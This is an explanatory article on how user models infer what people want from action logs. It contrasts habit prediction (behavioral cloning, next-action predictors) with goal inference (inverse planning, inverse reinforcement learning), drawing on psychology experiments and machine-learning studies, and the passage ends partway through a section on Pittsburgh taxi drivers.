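# Habit prediction versus goal inference in systems that model what users want

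## What past actions say about what a user wants

Many computer systems adjust what they do to the person using them. A film service decides what to show a subscriber first, and a robot arm can steer toward the cup its operator seems to be reaching for. The *user model* is the part of such a system that represents a particular user and guides how the system serves them. Engineers usually build it from an *action log*, a record of what the user did and in what situation, such as clicks, purchases or joystick movements. They can use the log for *habit prediction*, which forecasts the user's actions from past actions without representing what the actions are for, or for *goal inference*, which estimates the goal that best explains the actions, given a model of how goals lead to actions. A company whose product predicts habits may still advertise that it learns what its customers want. Often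 nobody notices the difference, because people mostly do what they mean to do.

### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. Three of the same researchers had introduced the example in a paper the year before. The pantry's makers promise that it will learn the owner's preferences. It keeps milk in stock and occasionally orders a sample of a food the owner had never heard of and turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and eats them whenever they are in reach. The owner used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags at home. The pantry replaces these with large bags, then orders more, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

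In Kleinberg and colleagues' story, the pantry fails its owner even though its maker's only aim is for people to enjoy it in the long run, so that they buy another or tell their friends. The forecast is accurate, since the owner does eat the Doritos. It also helps make itself true, because each extra bag in the kitchen leads to more eating, which the log records as further evidence of demand. The best clue to what the owner wanted was the old shopping pattern. Someone who could empty a large bag and keeps buying small ones is probably trying to hold back, and a log of food eaten leaves that out.

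### Prediction problems and inversion problems

In a prediction problem, the aim is to predict behavior, and the log already contains examples of that behavior. For instance, a supermarket deciding how many bags of Doritos to stock next week needs to know how many people will buy, not why. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *inversion problem* for cases where the aim is to learn a mental state, such as a preference. The behavioral data do not directly measure that state, so someone has to infer it from the behavior. The same purchase records could serve for either problem, depending on what the person using them wants to learn.

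They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine crew wants to locate the objects around it but has only the times that pulses of sound took to return. To convert those times into distances, the crew needs the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If the speed is *c*, an echo that returns after *t* seconds came from an object *ct*/2 away. (At 1,500 meters per second, roughly right for seawater, a two-second echo means 1,500 meters.) The physical model predicts echo time from distance, and the crew uses it in reverse to infer distance from echo time. More echoes would not help a crew that had no idea how fast sound travels. Similarly, more data on eating would improve the pantry's forecast of eating but would not help it infer the owner's preferences, unless its designers also had a model of how preferences lead to eating.

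Inferring preferences from behavior is harder than the comparison with sonar suggests. A navy can check a sonar reading against a known distance, but Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, by which they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They also concede that psychologists mostly establish the direction of an effect and seldom its size, and working backward from behavior to preferences requires sizes. A skeptic could say that reaching into the bag reveals the owner's preferences as well as buying small bags does, and nothing in the log can settle the question. Still, the owner in the story is lukewarm about keeping the pantry at all, so the system fails by its maker's own standard, whatever one thinks about true preferences.

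Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that even a partial inversion is useful. A pantry would already serve its owner better if it supplied the vegetables as usual and allowed for several explanations of the Doritos.

### Policies and reward functions

In the theory of decision-making, a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(*a* | *s*) for action *a* in situation *s*. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning each outcome a number for how good it is for the user. Habit prediction estimates the user's policy. If the owner opened a bag on 45 of the 50 evenings when one was on the shelf, a simple estimate of the probability of opening one in that situation is 0.9. Goal inference estimates the user's reward function, which requires an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would behave.

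*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, by Jara-Ettinger, reviews the idea that people predict what someone will do by running a mental model of that person forward from their supposed beliefs and desires, and infer those beliefs and desires by running the model in reverse. Goal inference therefore also produces forecasts of behavior, which is one reason an outsider can find it hard to tell which kind of user model a product contains.

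The 45 evenings show why the extra assumption matters. Suppose the owner values every bag and acts accordingly, skipping only the occasional evening. Or suppose the owner values two small bags a week and would rather not eat more, but gives in nine times out of ten when a bag is in sight. Both cases produce a policy of 0.9 in front of a stocked shelf, but they call for different shopping lists. Observing fifty more evenings with the same shelf would not distinguish them, but checking old purchases or asking the owner might. A system that assigns a probability to each possibility has what the technical literature calls a *belief*.

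Evidence about the two kinds of user model comes from several fields, each with its own terms. A *recommender system* selects and ranks items such as posts, films or products for each user, generally by predicting which ones the user will interact with. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss an audit of Facebook that found a gap between its feed's rankings and the preferences users stated. In *shared autonomy*, a person and a system control a machine together, and the system adds its own commands to the person's. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which two players, a human and a machine, share a reward function that only the human knows at the start.

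### Separating habits from goals in the laboratory

Experimental psychologists cannot ask animals what they want, so they have long had to infer it from behavior. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls the first a *goal-directed action*, which the animal performs because it remembers and values the goal, and the second a *habit*, which cues in the surroundings trigger without the animal having the goal in mind. The two can look alike as long as the rat stays hungry and pressing the lever still brings food.

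*Outcome devaluation* is the standard way to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter makes the result of an action worthless to the animal while the animal can't perform the action, then tests whether the animal still performs it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019). The experimenters then removed the lever and paired one of the foods with stomach illness until the rats refused to eat it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group, so both groups acquired an aversion but only the experimental group lost its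 reason to press.

Adams and Dickinson then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered food. If it had, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now produced something disgusting. Without food, any difference between the groups had to come from what the rats already knew. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group, and a follow-up test confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong, so the rats had been pressing at least partly for the food.

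With enough practice, an action can persist even after its outcome has lost its value. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, summarize a study that Adams published in 1982, in which some rats earned food with 100 lever presses and others with 500 before the food lost its value. The rats trained with 100 presses then pressed less, while those trained with 500 pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good. An observer with only the training records might well have taken the 500 presses as stronger evidence that the rats liked the food.

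Whether a repeated action reflects a goal or a habit depends on more than the number of repetitions. Bouton describes rats that still pressed for the sake of the food after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, when a tone signaled that food was available and only about half of the tones brought a reward. Under other procedures, about 360 presses can be enough to form a habit. Having a choice also matters. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half the children always had both butterflies to choose from, and half saw one at a time. Each group watched about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then played one cartoon repeatedly until the children tired of it. Afterward, children who had trained with a choice favored the butterfly for the other cartoon, but those who had trained on one butterfly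 at a time showed no such shift. If the same holds for software users, a log of choices between real alternatives is better evidence of their goals than an equally long log of responses to options shown one at a time.

### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) used the method in a campus cinema. They told 98 people that the study was about interest in films, and gave each person water and a box of popcorn to have during 15 minutes of trailers. They randomly assigned each person popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. They weighed the boxes before and after, and asked everyone how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people did much the same in a meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers.

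Nobody much liked the stale popcorn, including people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema. Yet in the cinema those people ate about 63 percent of the box whether it was fresh or stale. People with weak habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. In the meeting room, though, people with strong habits ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

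A second experiment, with 89 people in the cinema, used a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied. Strong-habit eaters who had their usual hand free again ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who had to eat with the other hand ate about 13 points less stale popcorn than fresh, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The results are less clear-cut than the story. Among strong-habit eaters in the cinema, the best estimate was still a ten-point gap in favor of fresh popcorn. The gap was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, but that doesn't show there was no gap. Neal and colleagues also recruited the meeting-room group separately, through flyers, so the people in the two settings may have differed somewhat. The argument rests on the overall pattern across habit strength, freshness and setting, which was statistically significant in both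 experiments, though not by a wide margin.

Habits have been harder to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to induce them. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one day or three to press keys for money, then made one of the outcomes cost them money. Three days of training produced no more persistence than one. The students who adjusted least also rated the costly outcome as more pleasant than the others did, and some had misunderstood the instructions. A person who carries on after a devaluation may therefore be acting from habit, or may still want the outcome. The popcorn study partly addresses this worry, because the habitual eaters too rated stale popcorn lower than fresh, by about one point on a seven-point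 scale.

Habit prediction would do very well on the cinema regulars, who eat most of their popcorn whether it is fresh or stale. It would fail in the meeting room, where the cinema habit no longer guided their eating. A system that took the amount eaten as proof that the popcorn was good would be wrong even in the cinema when the popcorn was stale.

### Habits as evidence about goals

Habits are compatible with goals. People usually form a habit by repeating something that got them what they wanted, and Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, argues that habits are an important way people reach long-term goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that cues activate habitual responses whatever the person's current goal, but that these responses can occur while the person is pursuing a goal.

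Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing, whether habit had prompted it and whether they intended it. Habit had prompted 65 percent of the actions, and 76 percent were in line with intention. Both were true of 46 percent, according to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025). By those figures, people intended about 71 percent of the actions that habit prompted and about 86 percent of the rest. A system that treated every habitual action as something the user wanted would be right about most of them, but its errors would amount to about a fifth of all actions.

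People's explanations of their own behavior are not reliable. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports an experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of 112 students' coffee drinking. In both, the strength of a habit predicted behavior at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants explained what they had done mainly by their inner states. Asking users why they did something is therefore useful, but their answers may understate the role of habit.

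### Three conditions that separate the two

Habit prediction and goal inference lead to much the same help when a user keeps doing sensible things in familiar surroundings. They lead to different help under three conditions.

A *new situation* is one that the action log covers thinly or not at all, such as when the cinema regular is in the meeting room or the pantry's owner has four guests staying for the week. Past frequencies give little guidance in these situations, but a correct estimate of the user's goal could help if the system can also work out which actions would serve that goal there.

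A *user error* is an action that falls short of what would best serve the user's own goal. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make as many as 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, so software trained to reproduce their diagnoses will reproduce those errors too. Goal inference does not automatically avoid this problem, because it needs an *error model*, an assumption about how the user's actions fall short. With a bad error model, it will mistake an error for what the user wants, or the reverse. The Doritos example is hard because one has to decide which of the owner's choices was the mistake.

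*Drift* is change over time in a user's goals, habits or circumstances that makes older data misleading. Even a long, detailed log may be out of date if the user has since changed jobs or given up meat. Goals and habits can change separately. The rats that had already made 500 presses kept pressing after they stopped wanting the food. A commuter whose bus route closes may switch to a bicycle overnight and still have the goal of being at work by nine.

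## Predicting the next action from past actions

The most direct way to turn an action log into a policy is *behavioral cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a model to reproduce the recorded actions in the recorded situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to 1964, and it is still one of the main ways of training robots.

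The log supplies pairs. Each pair holds a situation *s*, such as a camera image of the road or the last few screens on a phone, and the action *a* that the person took in it. An engineer chooses a type of model, usually a neural network, that gives every possible action a probability in whatever situation it receives. Training then adjusts the model to make the following sum as small as possible:

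sum over all recorded pairs of −log π(*a* | *s*)

A pair adds almost nothing to the sum if the model gave the recorded action a probability close to 1, and adds more as that probability approaches zero. The trained model is a policy, which a system can use to forecast what the person will do or to act in the person's place.

In the smart pantry's log, the owner opened a bag of Doritos on 45 of 50 evenings. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number, *p*, the probability that the owner opens the bag. The sum is then −45 log *p* − 5 log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, it is about 34.7 at *p* = 0.5, 16.3 at *p* = 0.9 and 23.5 at *p* = 0.99. The minimum is at exactly 0.9, the share of evenings on which the owner opened the bag.

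This sum contains situations, actions and the model's probabilities, but no term for the person's goal or for how good any outcome was for them. Training therefore returns 0.9 whether the owner values every bag or would rather hold back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the recordings as free of rewards, and its analysis doesn't assume that the person recorded acts well.

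Language models learn from text in the same way. Predicting the next word is a special case of behavioral cloning, in which the text so far is the situation and the next word is the action (Rohatgi, Block et al., *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, 2025).

Cloning can work with very little training. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that stores its demonstrations and looks up the ones that resemble the last few moments. It finds the blend of them that best reproduces those moments, then blends what the demonstrators did next in the same proportions to choose its own next actions. The controller receives no reward and no planned path, yet it performed competitively with large neural policies and in some cases outperformed them.

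### How small errors compound

A clone that is right 99.9 percent of the time on recorded data can still do badly when it acts. A careful driver's log mostly shows the car in the middle of the lane. If a clone trained on this log steers slightly wrong, the car drifts toward the edge of the road, where the log has few or no examples, so the clone's next command is more likely to be wrong too. Supervised learning assumes that a model will face the same kinds of situations it trained on, but the clone's own actions can lead it into different ones.

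*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra cost caused by a clone's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone, a model trained to copy a person's actions, picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the person visits, and each of the task's *T* steps has a cost between 0 and 1. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the person's by at most *T*²ε. If errors had no effect on later situations, the excess would be at most *T*ε.

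The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a task twice as long has twice as many chances for error, and each error has about twice as many later steps to affect. With ε = 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, errors that don't affect later steps would spoil 0.1 steps on average. If the first error instead makes the clone get every later step wrong, the average is about 4.9 spoiled steps, rising to about 18.8 in a task of 200 steps. The bound allows up to 10 and 40, respectively. Errors do grow quadratically in some problems, but they can grow much more slowly in tasks where they are easy to undo.

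Errors compound mainly when a system acts for the user, or when it forecasts many steps ahead by treating its own forecasts as if they had already happened. A keyboard that suggests the next word bases each suggestion on what the user has actually typed, so a bad suggestion has few consequences.

### Asking the person again

A well-known remedy is *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with a clone trained on ordinary recordings. The clone acts, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The engineer adds these new pairs of situations and actions to the old ones, trains a new clone on all of them, and repeats the cycle, finally keeping whichever clone did best on a validation test. In the driving example,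 the driver would keep supplying the correct steering command while the clone drifted toward the edge, so the data would include recoveries.

After enough rounds, the main part of the penalty falls to *uT*ε. Here *u* is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it, and ε is now the error rate in situations the clones themselves reach. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the penalty grows only in proportion to *T*. If one wrong action is ruinous, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

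DAgger's drawback for a user model is that the user has to keep saying what they would have done in situations they never encountered. An operator may do that for a robot, but few people would do it for their phone.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The 2010 bound became a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of the penalty came from counting errors one step at a time, and compared whole sequences of actions instead. The clone and the person follow the same path until the clone first departs from what the person would do, so the chance that it ever departs is the same whether measured along the person's path or the clone's. Minimizing the sum of negative log-probabilities keeps this chance low, and under certain conditions the guarantee does not weaken as the task gets longer.

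In tasks where every step counts, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the task's length. Doubling the length requires about twice as many recordings, compared with four times as many in the older analysis. If the total at stake is fixed, as when only success or failure counts, the number of recordings needed does not depend on length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse on longer tasks.

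The result holds only if the person always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent that person's policy and shares parameters across steps. Modern networks generally do share parameters, but people often act inconsistently. The pantry's owner, for example, opens the bag on only nine evenings out of ten. Foster and colleagues also proved that when behavior varies like this, the number of recordings needed again grows with the square of the length in the worst case, for any imitation method, including DAgger. The number can grow more slowly in tasks where errors are easy to correct.

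It is also hard to guarantee that a model can represent a person, since people act on things that no sensor records. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when it can't, errors can again grow with sequence length, because standard training fails to select a good approximation even when one is available. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) traces one such failure to rare situations, which can weigh so heavily in the sum that training loses accuracy in common situations to fit them. A few strange days could therefore make a model of someone's routine worse at predicting ordinary ones.

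Continuous actions, such as steering angles and joystick positions, raise a further difficulty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that if the clone's policy is smooth and deterministic, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof covers every method that learns only from recordings, including those that infer a reward function first, so switching from habit prediction to goal inference wouldn't remove the problem. Roboticists work around it by, for example, having the policy commit to several actions at a time or collecting demonstrations from a wide range of situations.

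### The brake light

More information can make a clone worse. In an example from de Haan and colleagues, two clones learn to drive from the same recordings, but one sees the road and the dashboard while the other sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first clone learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well. When the clone drives, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the clone keeps driving toward a pedestrian. Relying on a cue that accompanies an action without causing it is known as *causal confusion*.

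To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues let clones see the previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. These clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well as clones that couldn't see it, or never did as well. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action was better at predicting expert moves it hadn't trained on, but worse at playing.

They found the same pattern in another group's driving experiment, which used a realistic video game. A clone given the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one without it. When driving, however, it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. Choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out data, the usual test of a user model, would therefore have favored the worse driver.

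De Haan and colleagues' remedy trains one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then finds the right subset by experiment. In one version, an expert says what to do in situations where the candidate subsets lead to the most different actions. In the other, the system acts using the candidate subsets and favors those that earn the most reward. Both versions use information from outside the log, because recordings alone often aren't enough to distinguish a cause from a cue that accompanies it. Choosing by reward also adds a measure of how well things went, which cloning lacks.

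These experiments date from 2019, but the problem remains. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". In one familiar case, a driving model trained by imitation receives its own speed as an input and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A heating controller could fail in the same way. The heating is usually on if it was on ten minutes ago, so a model that copied the last setting would be right nearly all the time but would never turn the heating on by itself.

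Guo and colleagues ran into a version of this problem that more data can't fix. They trained a small add-on model on an operator's interventions to correct the commands of a robot's main model. When the add-on received those commands as input, it learned to cancel them and had to produce the whole action itself, which it was too small to do. Withholding the commands from the add-on solved the problem. Two hours of human data then raised the success rate from 10 to 53 percent in a task of plugging a connector into a socket.

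### A month of phone use

Systems built on language models have recently made it possible to try forecasting what a person will do in everyday life. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used screenshots from the phones of 20 people, covering four weeks in March and April 2021 and 1,837 hours of use. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, turned the screenshots into 359,219 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

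Their system, LongNAP, receives a user's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. It first writes a brief note on what the user seems to be doing and uses it to search its earlier notes. It then uses the results to write a fuller note, followed by the prediction. During training, another language model compares each prediction with what the user did next and scores the similarity from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of notes and predictions that scored well more likely. The researchers call this score a reward, but it measures only agreement with the user's behavior, so it isn't a reward function that represents the user's goal.

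Each person's model was trained on two weeks of data and tested on the fourth week. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. The same underlying model scored 0.21 after ordinary supervised training (behavioral cloning), and the best off-the-shelf model scored 0.27 when given examples of the user's past behavior. A score of 0.5 or more roughly means the system predicted the right actions but got some details or the order wrong. LongNAP reached this level in 17.1 percent of its predictions and in 25.9 percent of its most confident ones. When it had 20 tries, at least one reached this level 36.3 percent of the time.

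An assistant that acted on these predictions without being asked would usually do the wrong thing. Still, 17.1 percent is a substantial result for predicting eight actions in a row when each could be almost anything. A higher figure is probably possible, since LongNAP runs on a small open model and its scores were still rising when the budget ran out. Users' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two most predictable users did little on the phone except fill in surveys.

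LongNAP's notes often describe a user's preferences as well as their routines, so it may infer goals when that improves its predictions. But training rewards a note only for leading to a correct prediction, and Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the notes are accurate. They warn that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. This warning already applies in practice, because they have also released a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts.

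Online shopping allows a stricter test, because predictions can be checked against the exact next click. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 527 shopping sessions by 49 people. A language model without special training predicted the exact next action 7.3 percent of the time. Supervised training raised this to 35.1 percent, and adding reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions raised it to 39.6 percent. The models also received a profile of each shopper. Swapping in other people's profiles cut the best model's accuracy to 28.9 percent, so it was relying on information about the individual.

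Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the supervised training. The resulting model predicted a click for 831 of 902 test actions and never predicted that a shopper would leave without buying, although shoppers did so 40 times. Most shopper actions are clicks, so a system can score fairly well by predicting little else. But leaving without buying probably reveals more about what a shopper wanted than another click on a review does.

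### Four months through one person's glasses

A longer history ought to help a habit predictor, and *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much. One volunteer wore camera glasses on 108 days over about four months and recorded 795.5 hours of daily life. Language models described the recordings at five levels of detail, from single actions of about five seconds to activities of about 39 minutes. The study then had models predict what came next at 1,000 points in these recordings and 500 in an earlier dataset covering six people for a week. Each model had three guesses at each point, and only the best one counted. A score of 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match.

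One model received histories of different lengths, from only the latest event to about 30,000 events. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 events. For the volunteer's small actions, the score was 0.42 with one event, 0.53 with ten and 0.55 with a thousand, with no further gain from longer histories. Predictions of what the volunteer would say got worse, from 0.27 with ten events to 0.16 with the longest history, though this result is based on only 27 cases. A long history showed clearly that a discussion was under way but did little to indicate the next sentence, and the model produced vague summaries instead. Instructing it to predict the actual words restored the score.

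Older data may still be useful despite this plateau. The model in this test had no training on the volunteer's behavior and only received the history as text. LongNAP learned what to look up, and its average score dropped from 0.38 to 0.32 when Shaikh and colleagues removed its search in a test on five users. A long log seems to be more useful to a system that can pick out the relevant parts.

With 50 events of history, the best model in Meng and colleagues' main comparison scored 0.38 for predicting the next event. This score can't be compared with LongNAP's 0.38 because the two studies use different scales. Repeating the last event scored 0.21. Someone who is typing now will probably still be typing in five seconds, so a good part of the model's score requires no knowledge of the person. For the next ten events, the best models scored about 0.20 and repetition scored 0.14. Meng and colleagues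 attribute the drop to errors that build up along the predicted sequence. The models also tended to predict that the current activity would continue, and missed interruptions prompted by something the person saw.

In a comparison at only 24 points, the volunteer scored about as well as the strongest models at predicting their own next action, and four other people did worse. The volunteer presumably knew their own goals better than any model did. If the result holds up on a larger sample, knowing what someone wants may help little in predicting their next small action, and part of the gap to a perfect score may come from how unpredictable daily life is.

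### What habit prediction does well

Habit prediction doesn't require the engineer to list the goals a person might have, or to decide how a person with a given goal would behave and what mistakes they would make. This makes it usable where nobody has a good theory of the user, as with most of what people do on their phones. The same method works for predicting steering, shopping and text, and social media feeds rank posts using similar predictions. Researchers have also trained models to imitate human Minecraft players so that an AI assistant can practice with them.

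Predicting the next action from past ones also makes good use of data that systems already collect. Each user action is a new training example that nobody has to label. In the favorable case that Foster and colleagues analyze, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings. But the plateau in Meng and colleagues' experiment shows that a longer history of one person doesn't always bring the same benefit.

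Perhaps the greatest advantage of predicting the next action is that anyone can check the prediction by waiting. If a model predicts that a user will open their email next, what the user does within a minute shows whether it was right, and Shaikh and colleagues used this check as a training signal. An inferred goal usually can't be checked this way, because a user can act as predicted for a different reason, or have the goal and not act as predicted.

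Once a system acts on its forecast in a way that influences the user, as the smart pantry did, waiting to see what the user does is no longer a fair test of that forecast.

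## Inferring the goal behind an action

Goal inference needs a model of behavior, and a planner can provide one. A planner is a program that works out the best way to reach a goal, as a navigation app does. In *inverse planning*, the system looks for the goal that would have led the planner to act as the user did.

The calculation starts from a *goal set*, the goals the system is able to consider, with a probability for each. For every goal in the set, the planner works out how good each available action would be, and an error model turns these values into the probability that the user takes each action. The system then compares these probabilities with what the user actually did and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

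P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Here P(goal) is the belief before the action, and P(action | goal) comes from the planner and the error model. P(action) is the same for every goal and only scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. After each new action, the system repeats the update, starting from its latest belief.

Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the system can assign a high probability to a wrong goal when the true goal is missing from the set. If someone is walking to the dentist and the set contains only a café and a library, the system will split all the probability between those two.

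### A walker at a junction

If the error model assumed that people always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. The *Boltzmann model*, which takes its name and its form from physics, makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β (beta) sets how strongly a person favors actions with higher value. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so observing one gives no evidence about the person's goal. As β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Suppose the value of an action is the time it saves, and a person has two options, one of them two minutes slower. They take the slower one about 12 percent of the time if β = 1 per minute, and about once in 400 times if β = 3 per minute.

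Suppose a log shows that a walker went to the café on 18 of 20 mornings and to the library on the other two. The system therefore starts the next morning with probabilities of 0.90 for the café and 0.10 for the library. At a junction, the walker goes straight, which is two minutes slower than turning for someone going to the café and two minutes faster for someone going to the library. With β = 1, a café-goer would go straight with probability 0.12 and a library-goer with probability 0.88, about 7.4 times as high. This raises the odds of library to café from 1:9 to 7.4:9, and the library's probability from 0.10 to 0.45. A second straight move at a similar junction multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 0.86.

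A wrong value of β makes the system update the probabilities too slowly or too quickly. The first move would have raised the library's probability to only 0.23 with β = 0.5, but to 0.98 with β = 3.

How much a move reveals about the walker's goal also depends on where it is made. Café-goers and library-goers walk the same way before the first junction, so the probability stays at 0.10 however long that stretch is. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for situations in which people with different goals would act most differently. Its method also averages over several policies for each goal, since two people with the same goal may pursue it in different ways.

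On ordinary mornings, a model trained to copy the logged behavior may well forecast better than the goal model. If the walker turned on all 18 café mornings and went straight on the other two mornings, the clone predicts a turn with probability 0.90. The goal model predicts a turn with probability 0.80 because it assigns café-goers a 12 percent chance of missing the turn, though this walker never missed it on a café morning. Fitting β to the log could narrow the gap.

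### A closed road

Now suppose workers have closed the street to the café just past the turn. The clone still predicts the turn with probability 0.90, because the log contains no mornings when the street was closed. In the goal model, we can delete the street from the map and have the planner find another route. If going straight is now three minutes faster for a café-goer, the model predicts that they will do so with probability 0.95.

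The closure also makes going straight uninformative. Either walker would now do it, so the library's probability stays at about 0.09. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used a model of this kind to predict how an agent would act in new situations or when obstacles changed.

The goal model has an advantage only if someone has updated the map and the walker knows about the closure. A walker who hasn't heard about it will turn as usual, and the clone's forecast will be right. A more elaborate goal model could estimate what the walker knows, but it would have many more possibilities to evaluate.

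### Many reward functions fit the same behavior

Goals usually involve more than a destination. The walker may also care about hills, noise and rain, and trade them off against time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a whole reward function from behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and learns how to act.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) developed methods for inferring a reward function from observed behavior, because they considered the reward function the most succinct and transferable description of a task. For example, a policy for walking to a café has to give an action for every corner in town and is useless in another town, while the goal "get to the café quickly" is much shorter and applies in both.

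Ng and Russell started with the simplest case, a person who always acts optimally, and described every reward function that fits that person's behavior. There are a great many, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes all behavior optimal. Doubling every number in a reward function also leaves the best action unchanged. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. A computer can find one efficiently, but this is a rule for breaking ties, and the person may have a different reward function.

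People's mistakes help a system infer what they want. Under the Boltzmann model, a reward function of zero predicts that the walker turns half the time. A log of 18 turns in 20 mornings is about 1,600 times less likely under that function than under one that predicts turns 90 percent of the time. The system can rule out the zero function because the model assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But the formula contains only the product of β and value, so the system can't tell from the log whether the walker is careful and cares a little or is careless and cares a lot.

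Different goals can produce the same behavior until circumstances change. One person may walk to a café for the coffee and another because they like the tree-lined street that leads to it, and their logs would be identical. If the street closes, the first will take a longer route to the café, while the second might go to the park. An inferred reward function therefore transfers to a new situation only if the system has picked the right one from all those that fit the old data.

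### Twenty-five taxi drivers

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) offers a more principled way to choose. It describes each driving route by 22 totals, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and requires the model to match the drivers' totals on average. Many models can do that, including some absurd ones. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that one.

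The principle of maximum entropy excludes such models. Of all the ways to spread probability over the possible routes while matching the totals, it selects the most even one. The result is the Boltzmann model, applied to whole routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(−cost of the route)

Each route's penalty is a weighted sum of its features, and training finds the weights. If the model uses more interstate than the drivers did, training raises the penalty for interstate miles. It keeps adjusting the weights until the model's total for each feature matches the drivers' total.

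Applying the formula to whole routes can give different probabilities than applying it to one action at a time. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them start on the same road. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives one half to the route that starts on a different road and one quarter to each of the others, even though the driver has no reason to prefer any of them.

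Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for three months as they drove more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They trained one set of weights for all the drivers on 80 percent of the trips and tested it on the rest. Their comparison included Markov models, which predict from habit by counting what drivers did earlier at the same intersection, either after the same recent roads or on the way to the same area.

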